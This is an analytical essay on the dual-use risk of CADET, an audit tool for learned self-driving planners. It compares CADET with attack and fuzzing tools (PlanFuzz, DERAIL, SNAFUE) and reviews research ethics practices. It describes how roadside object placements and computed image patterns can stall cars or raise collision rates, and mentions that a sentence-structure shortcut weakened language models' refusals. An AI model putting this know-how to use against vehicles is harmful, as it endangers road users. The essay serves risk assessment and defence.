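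The list may also include objects that were not flagged. CADET computes an influence and a prior for every detected object. An attacker with the full table of results could use these figures to find objects that should matter but hardly affect the plan, though CADET does not do this itself. A developer who publishes the table therefore reveals more than one who publishes only the flags.

### What an attacker would still need

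To run such an audit on a company's planner, an attacker would first need white-box access. Researchers who test attacks often assume the attacker has this access. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that the attacker has the planner's full weights and architecture.

Access also affects how much computing a search takes. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) searched for traffic situations in which SparseDrive and another planner, DiffusionDrive, would crash, so that they could retrain the planners on them. They copied the part of each planner that chooses the path and searched with simple records of the scene, which took around 30 GPU-hours per planner. They estimate that searching with the complete planner and rendering a video for every candidate would take roughly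 4,300 GPU-hours.

Even with access, an attacker would need a real object that has the same effect as the query. CADET changes an entry in the planner's records, whereas the cameras and the detector must first register an object on the road. The detector may miss the object, misclassify it or put it in the wrong location. If part of the measured effect comes from the odd, zeroed record, there may be no real object that reproduces that part.

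Bouzidi and colleagues' results indicate how much weaker an attack can become as it gets closer to what an attacker could do on the road. When they altered the camera image slightly, recomputing the change for each frame, DiffusionDrive's rate of at-fault collisions rose from 1.0% to 38.4%. When they pasted a single computed pattern onto nearby vehicles in the images, the rate rose from 1.3% to 13.6%. A random pattern raised it to only 2.2%. The pasted patterns were also simulated, and a printed one would have to work despite dirt, glare and distance. Because these attacks use computed patterns, they do not show how well an ordinary object would work, but it would be subject to the same conditions.

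The effect would also have to last from one plan to the next, which CADET's audit could not show because it examined frames separately. *MirrorGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against false reflections in lidar (laser-based distance sensing), describes a simulation in which a phantom car made the planner in the driving software Autoware stop in every attack run. But as the vehicle came closer, the visible part of the phantom shrank, and the tracking software deleted it even though false signals were still arriving. The stop was not a shortcut, because Autoware was reacting sensibly to what looked like a car in its way, but the example shows that an effect strong enough to stop a vehicle can still depend on distance.

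Lighting may matter as well. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, artificially making the scene look like night shifted the plans of all six models more than removing a pedestrian near their path did. An object that changes a plan at noon may therefore have a different effect at dusk, though none of these studies tested this with roadside objects.

A weakness in one planner may not exist in another. Seyam and colleagues retrained each of their two planners on the dangerous scenes found for that planner and, separately, on those found for the other.

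| Planner | Collision rate before (%) | After training on its own scenes (%) | After training on the other planner's scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 28.0 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 37.5 | 19.2 | 30.8 |

SparseDrive gained nearly as much from DiffusionDrive's scenes as from its own, but DiffusionDrive kept only about a third of its improvement when trained on SparseDrive's. The experiment measures how well repairs carry over, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks. If attacks behave similarly, an attacker could learn something about a company's planner from a published audit of a research planner, but not reliably. Results for a single planner can also change with the location. When *Beyond the Leaderboard* moved its tests from Boston to Singapore, the models ranked in much the same order on several measures, but only 60% of the individual scores stayed within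 the range expected from Boston.

Finally, an attacker would need the changed plan to cause harm. *KG-ASG* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenarios for testing, notes that attacks usually succeed less often in closed-loop simulation than in open-loop tests, because a planner that is driving can still brake, steer or adjust its timing. Seyam and colleagues found that a planner can improve in open-loop tests without improving in closed-loop ones. Training DiffusionDrive on one set of near-miss scenes cut its open-loop collision rate from 1.67% to 0.63%, but its closed-loop collision rate rose slightly, from 37.5% to 38.8%. Guo and colleagues have not tested the shortcuts they found in closed-loop simulation, so it is still unclear whether any of them could cause a crash.

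### Needless braking and failure to brake

The shortcuts CADET looks for make a planner react too much, typically by braking when the road is clear. This can cause a rear-end collision if someone is following too closely to stop. Otherwise it causes a delay or blocks a lane. CADET does not flag failures to brake, where the planner reacts too little to something in its way. Those can cause a collision even without other traffic.

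Several recent tests suggest that failure to brake is common in learned planners. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into real driving scenes, directly on the path that the car had taken. They measured the effect of seeing the object as

effect = M(plan made with the object visible) − M(plan made without it)

where M is a safety score, and they scored both plans in the scene that contains the object. This separates a model that reacts from one that would have missed the object anyway. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects, but the six driving models they tested reacted weakly or hardly at all. In the best case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, 62% of the plans were still unsafe. When four of the models failed to avoid a collision, seeing the object had lowered their speed at impact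 by less than 2 km/h on average.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* reports a similar result from removing pedestrians. In 787 cases, the plan a model made with the pedestrian removed would have passed within a metre of where the pedestrian went. Including the pedestrian led to real avoidance in only 15 cases (1.9%). These were open-loop tests, but the problem also occurs in closed loop. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026), a driving model hit a car that had stopped ahead in 42% of 38 scenes, but in none when that car kept moving. Seyam and colleagues found that SparseDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.8% of its closed-loop collisions, so better detection alone would not have prevented most of them.

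These results make the audit look less useful to someone who wants to cause a serious crash. The objects it flags cause needless braking, which does damage only if other traffic is involved. The more direct danger comes from ordinary obstacles that the planner ignores, and an attacker doesn't need a list of shortcuts to know that an obstacle in the road is dangerous. The audit would be more useful to someone who wants to stop or delay cars from the roadside, where the object need not block anything and might not attract suspicion.

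The six models in *Beyond the Leaderboard* rarely avoided pedestrians who were in their way, yet their plans also shifted in response to pedestrians who required no reaction. The score corresponds to a typical shift of about 40 cm for the least steady model and about 9 cm for the steadiest. Making a planner react less to everything would reduce these needless shifts but worsen the failures to brake.

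### Can masking create a new weakness?

CADET's masking has this problem because it makes the planner ignore objects. Mistakes do no harm on the road as long as a developer uses masking only to study a planner. If a car applied it while driving, the planner could no longer respond to any object that was wrongly flagged.

The exemption for objects with a high prior would not prevent all such mistakes. A child standing still on the pavement, four metres to the side of the car's path, would have a prior of zero because the child is outside the corridor and not on a collision course. A careful driver would slow down anyway, and the child would have a large influence on a planner that has learned to do the same. On an otherwise empty street, CADET would then flag the child and delete the query. This follows from the published formula, but Guo and colleagues did not test such a case. However, when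 they chose the 12.9 m example, they left out scenes in which the masked plan would have reached a road user in the car's path, which suggests that masking can produce such plans.

A short gap in perception can be enough to cause a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulated motorway drives in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from the car's perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The car collided in 27.3% of runs. When the vehicle ahead reappeared, the car treated it as new and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. A lead vehicle would normally have a high prior, so CADET should rarely mask one. But an object whose score keeps crossing the threshold could vanish and return in the same way, and testing frames separately cannot reveal this.

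Publishing the rule would make these mistakes easier to predict. Anyone can estimate an object's prior from its kind, position and speed, without access to the planner. The mask that scores best on the insertion test removes everything with a low prior, so an outsider could work out most of what a car using it would ignore. CADET's own rule is harder to predict because it also depends on influence, which an outsider cannot measure directly.

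Keeping the rule secret would not remove the blind spot, because the planner could still miss a child who steps off the pavement, even with no attacker involved. It would be safer to treat a flag from the audit as a reason to look again. Pham Cong and colleagues do something similar when they re-examine the detections behind the current action at high resolution instead of deleting them. A closer look would not fix a shortcut triggered by a real mailbox, because the mailbox would still be there. The developer would have to retrain the planner on scenes in which mailboxes and braking do not go together, and then check that it still brakes for everything it should.

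## Have diagnostic tools for models served as attack tools before?

Researchers have often used the same procedure to diagnose a model and to attack it. PlanFuzz, SNAFUE and DERAIL, three tools published between 2022 and 2026, all search for inputs that make a model fail. The researchers who built each tool also carried out the attacks, using simulation, recorded data or collections of photographs, so none of the three cases involved an outsider using a published diagnosis against a system in use. The amount of work needed to turn a weakness into an attack varied greatly from tool to tool.

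### One search for testing, attack and defence

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a neural network resist adversarial examples. The developer looks for the most harmful version of each training input and trains the network to handle it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

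min over θ of average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

The input x might be a camera image, and y is the right answer. The network f has parameters θ, and the loss L measures how wrong its output is. The change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes the developer wants to guard against, such as ones too faint for a person to notice. The part in square brackets searches for the change that makes the network most wrong. The outer part adjusts the parameters so that the network does as well as possible against that change.

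The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent. The program starts from some δ and calculates which small adjustment would raise the loss fastest. It makes that adjustment, moves δ back to the nearest point of S if it has left S, and repeats this a few dozen times at most. The calculation runs backwards through the whole network, so it requires white-box access.

A developer who trains a network this way alternates between running the search and updating the parameters. A tester runs only the search, on a finished network, and reports how often it succeeds. An attacker also runs only the search, but on someone else's network, and keeps the δ it finds. All three can use the same search code. When Bouzidi and colleagues attacked driving planners with DERAIL, for instance, they used projected gradient descent and cited Madry and colleagues for it.

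The same pattern works with changes other than altered pixels. Seyam and colleagues search for traffic scenes that make a planner crash, which is the inner search, then retrain on those scenes, which is the outer step. CADET's audit is similar but much simpler, since it tries each deletion in turn without any optimisation.

The attacker has an advantage even when both sides use the same algorithm. Training protects a network only against the changes in S, and an attacker can use others. A planner that resists faint changes to its camera images may still brake for a roadside mailbox, because adding a mailbox is not a faint change. The developer also has more work to do, repeating the search throughout training for every kind of change that matters, while the attacker needs only one change that works.

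### PlanFuzz and the needless stop

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes PlanFuzz, a tool that searches for situations in which a self-driving car stops or gives up a manoeuvre without good reason. Such stops also happen without an attacker. The paper's example is a Waymo taxi that got stuck for more than ten minutes at traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. Waymo has not explained the cause, but Wan and colleagues suspect the planner, because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly.

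PlanFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that feeds another program large numbers of generated inputs until one of them produces a fault. Wan and colleagues ran it on three planners from open-source driving systems: two versions of Baidu's Apollo and one version of Autoware. All three follow hand-written rules, so they have no learned shortcuts, but the symptom is the same because the car reacts to an object that should not matter.

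A tool that looks for unjustified stops needs a definition of a justified one. CADET relies on its physics prior for this. Wan and colleagues instead wrote down conditions, which they call planning invariants, based on ordinary driving norms such as those in California's driver handbook. For a car that is following its lane, the invariant is roughly:

every object is off the road, in another lane or following behind → the planner does not stop

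PlanFuzz generates boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles around the car, moves any that violate the conditions to a permitted position, and runs the planner. If the planner stops anyway, the tool has found a weakness. Wan and colleagues limited the search to things a person could bring to the scene, leaving out the weather and the shapes of buildings. They designed PlanFuzz for developers, but because of this limit, an attacker could set up any scenario it finds.

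These planners choose between a few actions, such as stopping and driving on. The chosen action often stays the same as an object moves closer to the position that would trigger a stop, so the action alone provides little guidance for the search. PlanFuzz therefore uses intermediate values in the planner's code to calculate how close each scene came to triggering a stop. It then builds new scenes from the closest ones.

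Starting from scenes known to lead to a weakness, the full tool took an average of 46 seconds to find each weakness. It took 4.5 times as long without guidance from the code, and 3.6 times as long without the step that keeps objects in permitted positions. A general-purpose fuzzer with neither feature found nothing in 24 hours. These results give some idea of how much inside knowledge speeds up a search, although they compare versions of a tool, not people with and without an audit.

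PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown weaknesses, and seven of them can bring the car to a permanent stop.

| Situation | Planner | Weaknesses | What triggers them | Worst effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | 1 | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Following a lane | Autoware | 2 | Objects beside the lane, or vehicles in other lanes | Permanent stop |
| Changing lane or passing an obstacle | Apollo | 3 | A vehicle behind, or objects near the obstacle | Permanent stop |
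| Crossing a junction | Apollo | 3 | Pedestrians or parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |

The lane-following weaknesses show how a sensible rule can go wrong. The planner keeps a fixed safety margin from every object at the side. If w is the width of the lane, b the margin and c the width of the car, objects on both sides can lead the planner to conclude that the car will not fit:

w − 2b < c

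On a narrow road this can be true even though the lane itself is empty.

The two objects may work only as a pair, so a search that adds objects one at a time could miss them. CADET deletes objects one at a time, which would register both, since removing either frees the lane. But CADET might still not flag them, because what it counts as irrelevant depends on the corridor the auditor sets. In the SparseDrive audit, the corridor extended 2 m to either side, so an object just outside a narrow lane would fall within it and could have a prior high enough to exempt it.

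Like CADET, PlanFuzz changes the planner's list of objects and bypasses the sensors and the detector. Wan and colleagues therefore checked whether three of the weaknesses would also appear in the complete driving software. In simulation, a car running Autoware stopped about 10 m from two cardboard boxes at the roadside and was still there half an hour later. A car running Apollo got stuck at an empty junction because of parked bicycles. In the third simulation, a vehicle closely following a car running Apollo kept it from changing lanes, so it missed its turn.

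They also marked out a lane in a car park, put a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove past in a car fitted with lidar. When they ran Autoware on the recording, it detected both objects and output a stop decision in every frame. A person drove the car for safety, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if the car had stopped in traffic. CADET's findings have not passed either of these checks.

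### Why the weaknesses were hard to repair

One of the nine was probably a programming error, which a patch could correct. Wan and colleagues judged the other eight hard to fix because they come from cautious margins and rules that may also prevent accidents. One of these rules makes Apollo wait at a crossing for a pedestrian who is standing off the road. This is excessive caution under the invariant, but a person standing next to a crossing may well be about to step onto it. A smaller margin would get the car moving but leave it less time to react. Wan and colleagues suggested margins that shrink at low speed, or software that recognises suspicious arrangements of roadside objects, but left both to later work.

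PlanFuzz's output is in one respect more useful to an attacker than to a developer. The tool returns example placements that trigger a weakness, but not the full range of them. An attacker needs only one example to stop a car. A developer can use that example to find the faulty rule, but needs the full range to be sure that a repair is complete. Like other tests of this kind, PlanFuzz also cannot show that no weaknesses remain.

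Wan and colleagues released the code and videos of the attacks. PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code, which would normally keep outsiders from using it, but Apollo's and Autoware's source code is public. Neither the paper nor the university's announcement, published by UCI News, mentions whether they told the developers beforehand. In the announcement, Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, points out that a car cannot tell an object left by accident from one placed on purpose, and that "both can cause erratic driving behavior."

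Apollo's weaknesses were still present in version 6.0, the newest at the time, and it is unclear whether Baidu has fixed them since. *SafePlanner* (2026), a more recent fuzzer, also looks for hazardous behaviour in Apollo, but that does not show whether these particular weaknesses remain. Wan and colleagues tested only the public code, and Baidu's own taxis may run different software.

*SafePlanner* also explains why tools for developers tend to require access to a planner's internal states. A planning failure often builds up over several frames, and finding which part of the planner caused it is slow without that access. The access that makes PlanFuzz's search fast therefore also helps developers trace faults.

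### DERAIL and the choice between paths

DERAIL was designed as an attack, and it shows what an attacker can do without an audit. Bouzidi and colleagues used it against DiffusionDrive and three versions of another planner, GTRS. All four planners choose from a fixed set of candidate paths, which in GTRS contains between 4,096 and 16,384 paths. A learned scoring stage rates every candidate using the camera images, and the planner outputs the one with the highest score, with no separate safety check afterwards. If a safe path and an unsafe one have similar scores, a slight change to the images can reverse their order and make the planner switch from one to the other.

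Bouzidi and colleagues found such changes by searching for those that made the planner's output more dangerous, pushing it to drive ahead regardless of traffic, leave the road or brake abruptly. They did not need to know the right path for a scene. They compared DERAIL with three other attacks that also altered only the front camera's image, under the same limit on how far each pixel could change. One raised the error the planner was trained to minimise, and another distorted the planner's internal representation of the image. The third, DP-Attacker, comes from research on robot arms and raises a similar training error in a different way.

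| Collision rate (%) | No attack | Raise error | Distort representation | DP-Attacker | DERAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0 | 9.1 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 38.4 |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3 | 29.8 | 16.0 | 17.9 | 50.7 |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5 | 30.7 | 11.2 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 25.8 |

Distorting the representation had practically no effect on DiffusionDrive's collision rate and lowered that of GTRS-Dense. The results depended heavily on the search's objective. Bouzidi and colleagues also measured how well the direction of each search matched the direction leading to a collision, on a scale from −1 to 1. On two recorded drives, DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50, while DP-Attacker scored close to zero. A search designed only to cause planner errors may seldom make the planner drive dangerously.

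Bouzidi and colleagues report that DERAIL succeeded against every planner in 100% of cases, but they count any fall in the driving score as a success. By that standard, a random pattern pasted onto vehicles in the images succeeded against DiffusionDrive in 45% of cases while lowering the average score by only 0.5%, so the collision rates are more informative.

An audit like CADET would supply little of what DERAIL needs. DERAIL requires the planner's weights, a path for gradients from the camera's pixels to the scores, and a definition of dangerous driving. CADET's list of objects includes neither gradients nor a measure of danger. Someone with the access DERAIL requires could run the attack without the list. The attack also needs little computing power, since the search took a second or two per image on one ordinary graphics card.

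The altered images also worked poorly on planners other than the one Bouzidi and colleagues had computed them for. Almost none of the effect carried over between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, though some did within the GTRS family. An alteration computed for GTRS-DP raised the collision rate of GTRS-Dense from 6.3% to 10.1%, while one computed for GTRS-Dense itself raised it to 20.3%. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute this partial transfer to the image-processing network that the GTRS planners share. A company that builds its planner from public components may therefore inherit some of their weaknesses, even if it keeps the finished planner secret.

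An attack can also work as a diagnosis. When Bouzidi and colleagues altered one camera's image at a time, GTRS-DP's collision rate rose from 14.7% to 54.1% for the front camera, but only to 25.4% and 18.9% for the left and right cameras. DiffusionDrive's rose from 0.9% to 44.3% for the front camera and to about 41% for either side camera. DiffusionDrive is thus almost as sensitive to its side cameras as to its front camera, which its developers would want to know. An audit would still have to check whether the side cameras have as much effect on ordinary plans, because sensitivity to the worst possible change is not quite the same as everyday reliance.

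The attack results are also relevant to repairing the planners. Simple treatments of the input images, such as smoothing, reduced DiffusionDrive's collision rate under attack from 44.3% to 27.2% at best, and helped the GTRS planners little or not at all. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend training that widens the gap between the scores of safe and unsafe paths, or a conventional geometric check on the chosen path. SparseDrive does a similar check when it rejects candidate paths that would hit another road user, but that check relies on SparseDrive's own detections, which an attacker might also be able to disturb.

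### Explanations that guide attacks

Researchers build interpretability tools to explain why a model produces a certain output, and some have used the explanations to design attacks. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) lists nine successful examples from three earlier works. All nine are copy/paste attacks, in which pasting one ordinary picture into another makes an image classifier mislabel the result. The targets were classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

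Earlier researchers used tools such as feature visualisation, which generates images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network, and network dissection, which matches parts of a network to recognisable concepts. The researchers studied the resulting explanation, guessed which picture might confuse the classifier, tried it and adjusted the guess. The explanation narrowed the search, but these attacks remained small demonstrations because the rest was manual trial and error.

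Casper and colleagues built a tool that automates this work, called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding is the list of numbers with which a network represents an image. SNAFUE first computes artificial patches that make the classifier confuse one category with another. People find such patches hard to interpret, so the tool then looks for ordinary pictures that produce a similar response inside the network and tests the most promising ones. Casper and colleagues searched 265,457 pictures this way. The network has to process each picture only once, so the search takes far less computation than pasting every picture into every test image. SNAFUE found working pictures for all nine of the earlier attacks without human help.

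Casper and colleagues then ran SNAFUE on all 1,000 categories. They paired each category with the five that the classifier most easily confused with it, and SNAFUE selected ten pictures for each of the 5,000 pairs. Of these 50,000 pictures, 6.9% produced the intended wrong label at least half the time. In a control experiment, they cut patches from photographs of the target category, so that a photocopier, say, would have a piece of a printer pasted onto it. Of these patches, 10.4% worked at least half the time, so someone who only wanted to fool the classifier would have done better with the control patches. SNAFUE's pictures are more interesting to a developer, because the tool excludes any that the classifier already associates with the target category.

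The results were much weaker for categories that have little in common. With road safety in mind, Casper and colleagues tried to make the classifier mistake items of clothing, which usually appear with people, for traffic-related objects such as tow trucks and street signs. Only one of 1,000 pictures worked at least half the time. A little over half worked on at least one image, which matters less to an attacker who needs a dependable effect. The experiment also used a general image classifier rather than a car's pedestrian detector, and a wrong label would not necessarily make a car manoeuvre wrongly.

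Some of the confusions SNAFUE found are shortcuts like those planners learn. A cat in the picture makes the classifier label an envelope as a carton, and a young child makes it label a tandem as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these to biases in the training photographs, where cats presumably appear more often with cartons than with envelopes. Other confusions, such as the one between black and white birds and killer whales, seem to come from how the network represents images. A developer could respond to the first kind by adding training photographs of cats with envelopes.

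There is also evidence that SNAFUE helps defenders. In a separate study, Casper and colleagues planted hidden faults in a network and tested how well nine tools helped people find them. SNAFUE was among the most successful. Its advantage is that people can describe what it finds in a few words. If an engineer learns that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope makes the network label it a carton, they know which photographs to collect, and somebody who wants to cause the error knows which picture to use. Neither could do much with a patch of computed noise without further analysis. SNAFUE's code is public, and Casper and colleagues suggest future work such as using it to find harmful biases in deployed systems and adapting it to language models.

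In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib and colleagues (2025) released a test for language models' reliance on sentence structure and found that this shortcut also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests. An audit meant to check reliability can therefore reveal a security weakness.

### What makes a diagnosis directly usable

The access needed to find a weakness can differ from the access needed to exploit it. PlanFuzz requires source code, but someone who has never seen the code could try to stop a car by putting a box at the side of the road, given a description of the right placement. DERAIL's strongest attacks, however, require someone to alter the images inside the car and to compute the alterations for that particular planner.

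| Tool | Access needed for the search | Output | Effect that counts as a finding | Closest test to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanFuzz | Source code | Placements of ordinary objects | The car stops or gives up a manoeuvre | Recording from a real car |
| DERAIL | Weights and gradients | Altered images or computed patterns | The planned path becomes more dangerous | Simulated patterns on vehicles |
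| SNAFUE | Weights and gradients | Ordinary pictures | A chosen wrong label | Pictures pasted into photographs |
| CADET | The planner's object records | List of detected objects | The plan changes and the object looks irrelevant | Recorded camera images |

PlanFuzz's findings are the easiest to use in an attack, because each one lists ordinary objects, where to place them and a harmful effect the tool has already confirmed. SNAFUE's pictures are just as easy to obtain, but it is unclear what a wrong label would lead to. DERAIL confirms that the effect is dangerous, at least by the standards of its benchmark, but its output is hard to reproduce on a real road.

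CADET's list is closest in form to PlanFuzz's output, since both refer to recognisable objects in particular positions. It is less directly usable, because an attacker would still have to turn an entry into a real object with a harmful effect. PlanFuzz and its authors had already done most of this work.

A finding's value to an attacker also depends on how long the weakness lasts. If a developer can patch it, the finding loses its value once the patch reaches the cars. Eight of the nine weaknesses PlanFuzz found could not simply be patched, because the fix would have made the planner less cautious. Learned shortcuts may fall between these two cases, since removing one means retraining and rechecking the planner.

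Developers would also want most of the features that make a diagnosis easy to misuse. A list of named objects is easier to act on than a table of internal values, and a confirmed stop is a better reason to retrain a planner than a small shift in its path. Wan and colleagues expect that PlanFuzz could also work on learned planners if gradients replaced its measure of how close the code came to stopping the car. Such a tool would search for objects that are not yet in the scene and keep only those that stop the car. CADET does neither, though doing both would make it a better audit.

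## What does calling a tool defensive change?

Wan and colleagues designed PlanFuzz for developers, yet each weakness it finds comes with instructions for stopping a car. CADET's output is harder to misuse, but its code also runs the same for developers and attackers, so calling CADET defensive can reduce misuse only by changing what people do. The label could affect who uses the tool and how, what reviewers demand before publication, and how a court judges its makers.

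### Users, defaults and warnings

The label probably influences developers most. An engineer who wants to run outside code on a company's planner may need permission, which is easier to get for a safety diagnostic than for an attack tool. The label could therefore bring in more defenders, even if it deters no attackers. It may also discourage people without a firm plan to do harm, such as a student who wonders whether the method could stop a driverless taxi, though it won't deter someone who has already decided to stop one. Both effects are plausible, but Guo and colleagues give no evidence for either.

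Guo and colleagues stress that CADET needs no retraining and no labelled data, and that auditing an object in their artificial scenes takes 0.025 milliseconds. This helps a developer who has to check every new version of a planner, but it would save an attacker the same effort.

An accurate description of a tool's purpose does not prevent misuse. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of remote-desktop software. Technicians use it to repair computers remotely, and criminals use it to keep control of networks they have broken into. Security staff reduce the risk by establishing what normal use looks like, which makes unusual connections easier to spot. Carmakers could not monitor CADET this way, because an attacker would run it on a private computer. They would notice nothing until objects appeared at the roadside.

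Harmless default settings mostly hold back people who could not have carried out an attack anyway. Guo and colleagues release the generator for their artificial scenes, the audit and masking code, the settings for each experiment, and scripts that reproduce every table and figure. Anyone who runs the scripts unchanged will audit a public research planner on public recordings and get mostly averages. An attacker would want the largest value instead, which takes a trivial change to the code. Connecting the code to another planner takes skill and access, whatever the documentation recommends.

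Documentation can do more for honest users, who may cause harm by misreading a result. Yang and colleagues' method maps the parts of the camera images that a planner relies on. They see the most direct risk of their work as someone taking its risk scores as proof that a planner is safe. Their AUROC of 0.77 means that if one plan would hit an obstacle and another would not, the score ranks the dangerous plan as riskier about 77% of the time. Yang and colleagues warn readers not to treat the other 23%, which is not a crash rate, as an acceptable remaining risk.

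A low score does not guarantee a good plan either. On scenes that Yang and colleagues had not used to fit the score, the highest-scoring tenth of the samples contained only 40 to 42% of those with the largest path errors. A developer who checked only that tenth would miss more than half of the worst plans. They call their framework "diagnostic rather than certificatory" and recommend closed-loop tests alongside it. An engineer may well respond by running those tests. The warning would not hinder an attacker, who can tolerate many failed attempts if one succeeds. The paper does not discuss attackers.

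CADET needs a similar warning, because a planner with no flagged objects may still react to things that have no query. Guo and colleagues describe several limits of the audit elsewhere in their paper, but their impact statement covers only deliberate misuse.

### The promise to stay in simulation

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a method for training a driving system in hostile traffic. A second program controls another vehicle and learns which manoeuvres lower the driving system's score the most. The driving system then trains against those manoeuvres, and the two keep training in turn. The impact statement in the paper's first version acknowledges that someone could maliciously use such techniques to look for vulnerabilities. It calls the framework a "defensive mechanism" and identifies no specific risk to society,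 on the grounds that the attacks take place only in simulation.

The word "defensive" describes part of what ADV-0 does, because its training repairs some of the weaknesses it finds. After this training, the crash rate in simulated test drives fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART, both learned planners. CADET's masking, by contrast, leaves the shortcuts in the planner.

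The argument from simulation is weaker because it concerns where the researchers ran the attacks, not where the attacks would work. ADV-0 produces a path for another vehicle that a human driver could follow, at least roughly. The researchers also claim that training against these attacks prepares a car for rare events in real traffic. To support this, they simulated dangerous situations taken from real recordings. When the surrounding traffic reacted to the car, systems trained with ADV-0 had near misses in 63% of these situations, compared with 90% for systems trained only on the recorded traffic. If the attacks are realistic enough for the training to carry over to real traffic, some of the weaknesses they expose probably exist there too.

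### What researchers write and what they do

Confining an experiment to a simulator protects people during the research, but not from later users of the method. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, found that many researchers provide only the first kind of protection. They examined 54 papers on AI agents designed to test security by breaking into computer systems on their own. In 91% of the papers, the researchers described safeguards for the experiment, such as an isolated network or a person who approves each command. In 57%, they recognised that others could misuse the agent. Only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as restricting access to the code or explaining how to defend against such agents. Half released their code or the agent's prompts.

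Recognising the risk did not reliably lead to action. Of the 31 papers that mentioned dual use, 23% reported a concrete countermeasure, compared with 4% of the other 23 papers. With so few papers, that difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer when Happe and Cito also counted general security advice, which raised the shares to 52% and 9%. Researchers often acknowledged the risk and still released their code or prompts. Of the papers that released either, 70% mentioned dual use, compared with 44% of those that did not.

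These figures depend on what the researchers chose to report. Only four papers reported withholding or restricting code for security reasons, while 23 did not mention whether the code was available. Some researchers in the second group may have kept their code private as a precaution. If all of them did, and general advice counts as a countermeasure, the share of papers with some countermeasure rises to 70%.

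The comparison with audit tools is imperfect. A hacking agent can attack whatever system its user chooses, whereas CADET needs access to a planner's internals and produces only a list, so a missing countermeasure matters less for CADET. It is also unclear how CADET would score in this study. Guo and colleagues announce a code release without mentioning any restrictions, which would count against them. They also supply masking, which might count as a countermeasure, although nobody has tested it against deliberately placed objects.

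Lent and colleagues provide the evidence closest to CADET's case, because their sample includes papers that propose defences. They read 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing systems. Of these, 41 did not discuss ethics, and 37% mentioned misuse. Claims that the work carried no risk came more often from papers on defences. Some of these papers described misuse as unlikely or impossible. Another paper warned that attackers could study its defence to find a way around it.

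A defensive label may make researchers less careful, because people who see their work as protection may not look hard for ways to misuse it. Lent and colleagues support this point with examples but give no count, so it is unclear how common the attitude is. Guo and colleagues avoided this mistake by naming the risk of misuse.

Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers plan for harm reduction from the start of a project instead of adding a statement at the end. For an audit tool, this could mean deciding early whether developers need each object's exact position to make a repair, or only its type and rough distance.

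Requiring researchers to write impact statements does not ensure that they think about misuse. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began to require a statement of broader impact with every submission. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) reviews 88 of these statements, all from papers on attacking or defending machine-learning models. Of these, 58 mostly repeated the paper's conclusions or plans for future work. Only 45 mentioned any negative effect, and 23 named a security harm, usually that someone could use a published attack.

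These papers are close to CADET in subject. When researchers gave a specific application for their work, it was usually self-driving cars or health care. But the requirement to write such statements was new, and researchers may have become better at it since.

Albert and colleagues found that 26% of papers named misuse or a security harm, compared with 37% for Lent and colleagues and 57% for Happe and Cito. The differences may not reflect a trend, because the three studies used different definitions and a hacking agent is more obviously dangerous than a new training method. None of the studies tracked who used the published code or whether anyone misused it. They therefore show that many researchers write statements without taking further steps, but not that the statements fail to reduce misuse.

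### What reviewers can demand

Reviewers can require evidence that a tool is defensive before the paper is published, and sometimes before the code is released. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. In the table, "if relevant" means a conference encourages the item or asks for it only under certain conditions.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Benefits and harms | Countermeasures | Possible misuse |
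|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | If relevant |
| IEEE S&P | Required | If relevant | If relevant | No rule |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule |
| ACM CCS | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant | If relevant |
| NDSS | If relevant | Required | If relevant | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, but none requires every paper to discuss misuse. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance. USENIX Security, which has the most detailed rules, requires authors to identify the people their work affects, weigh the harms, and explain why they decided to go ahead. They must also list their countermeasures or, if they have none, the risks that remain. Four of the conferences have conditional rules on reporting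 weaknesses to those who can repair them.

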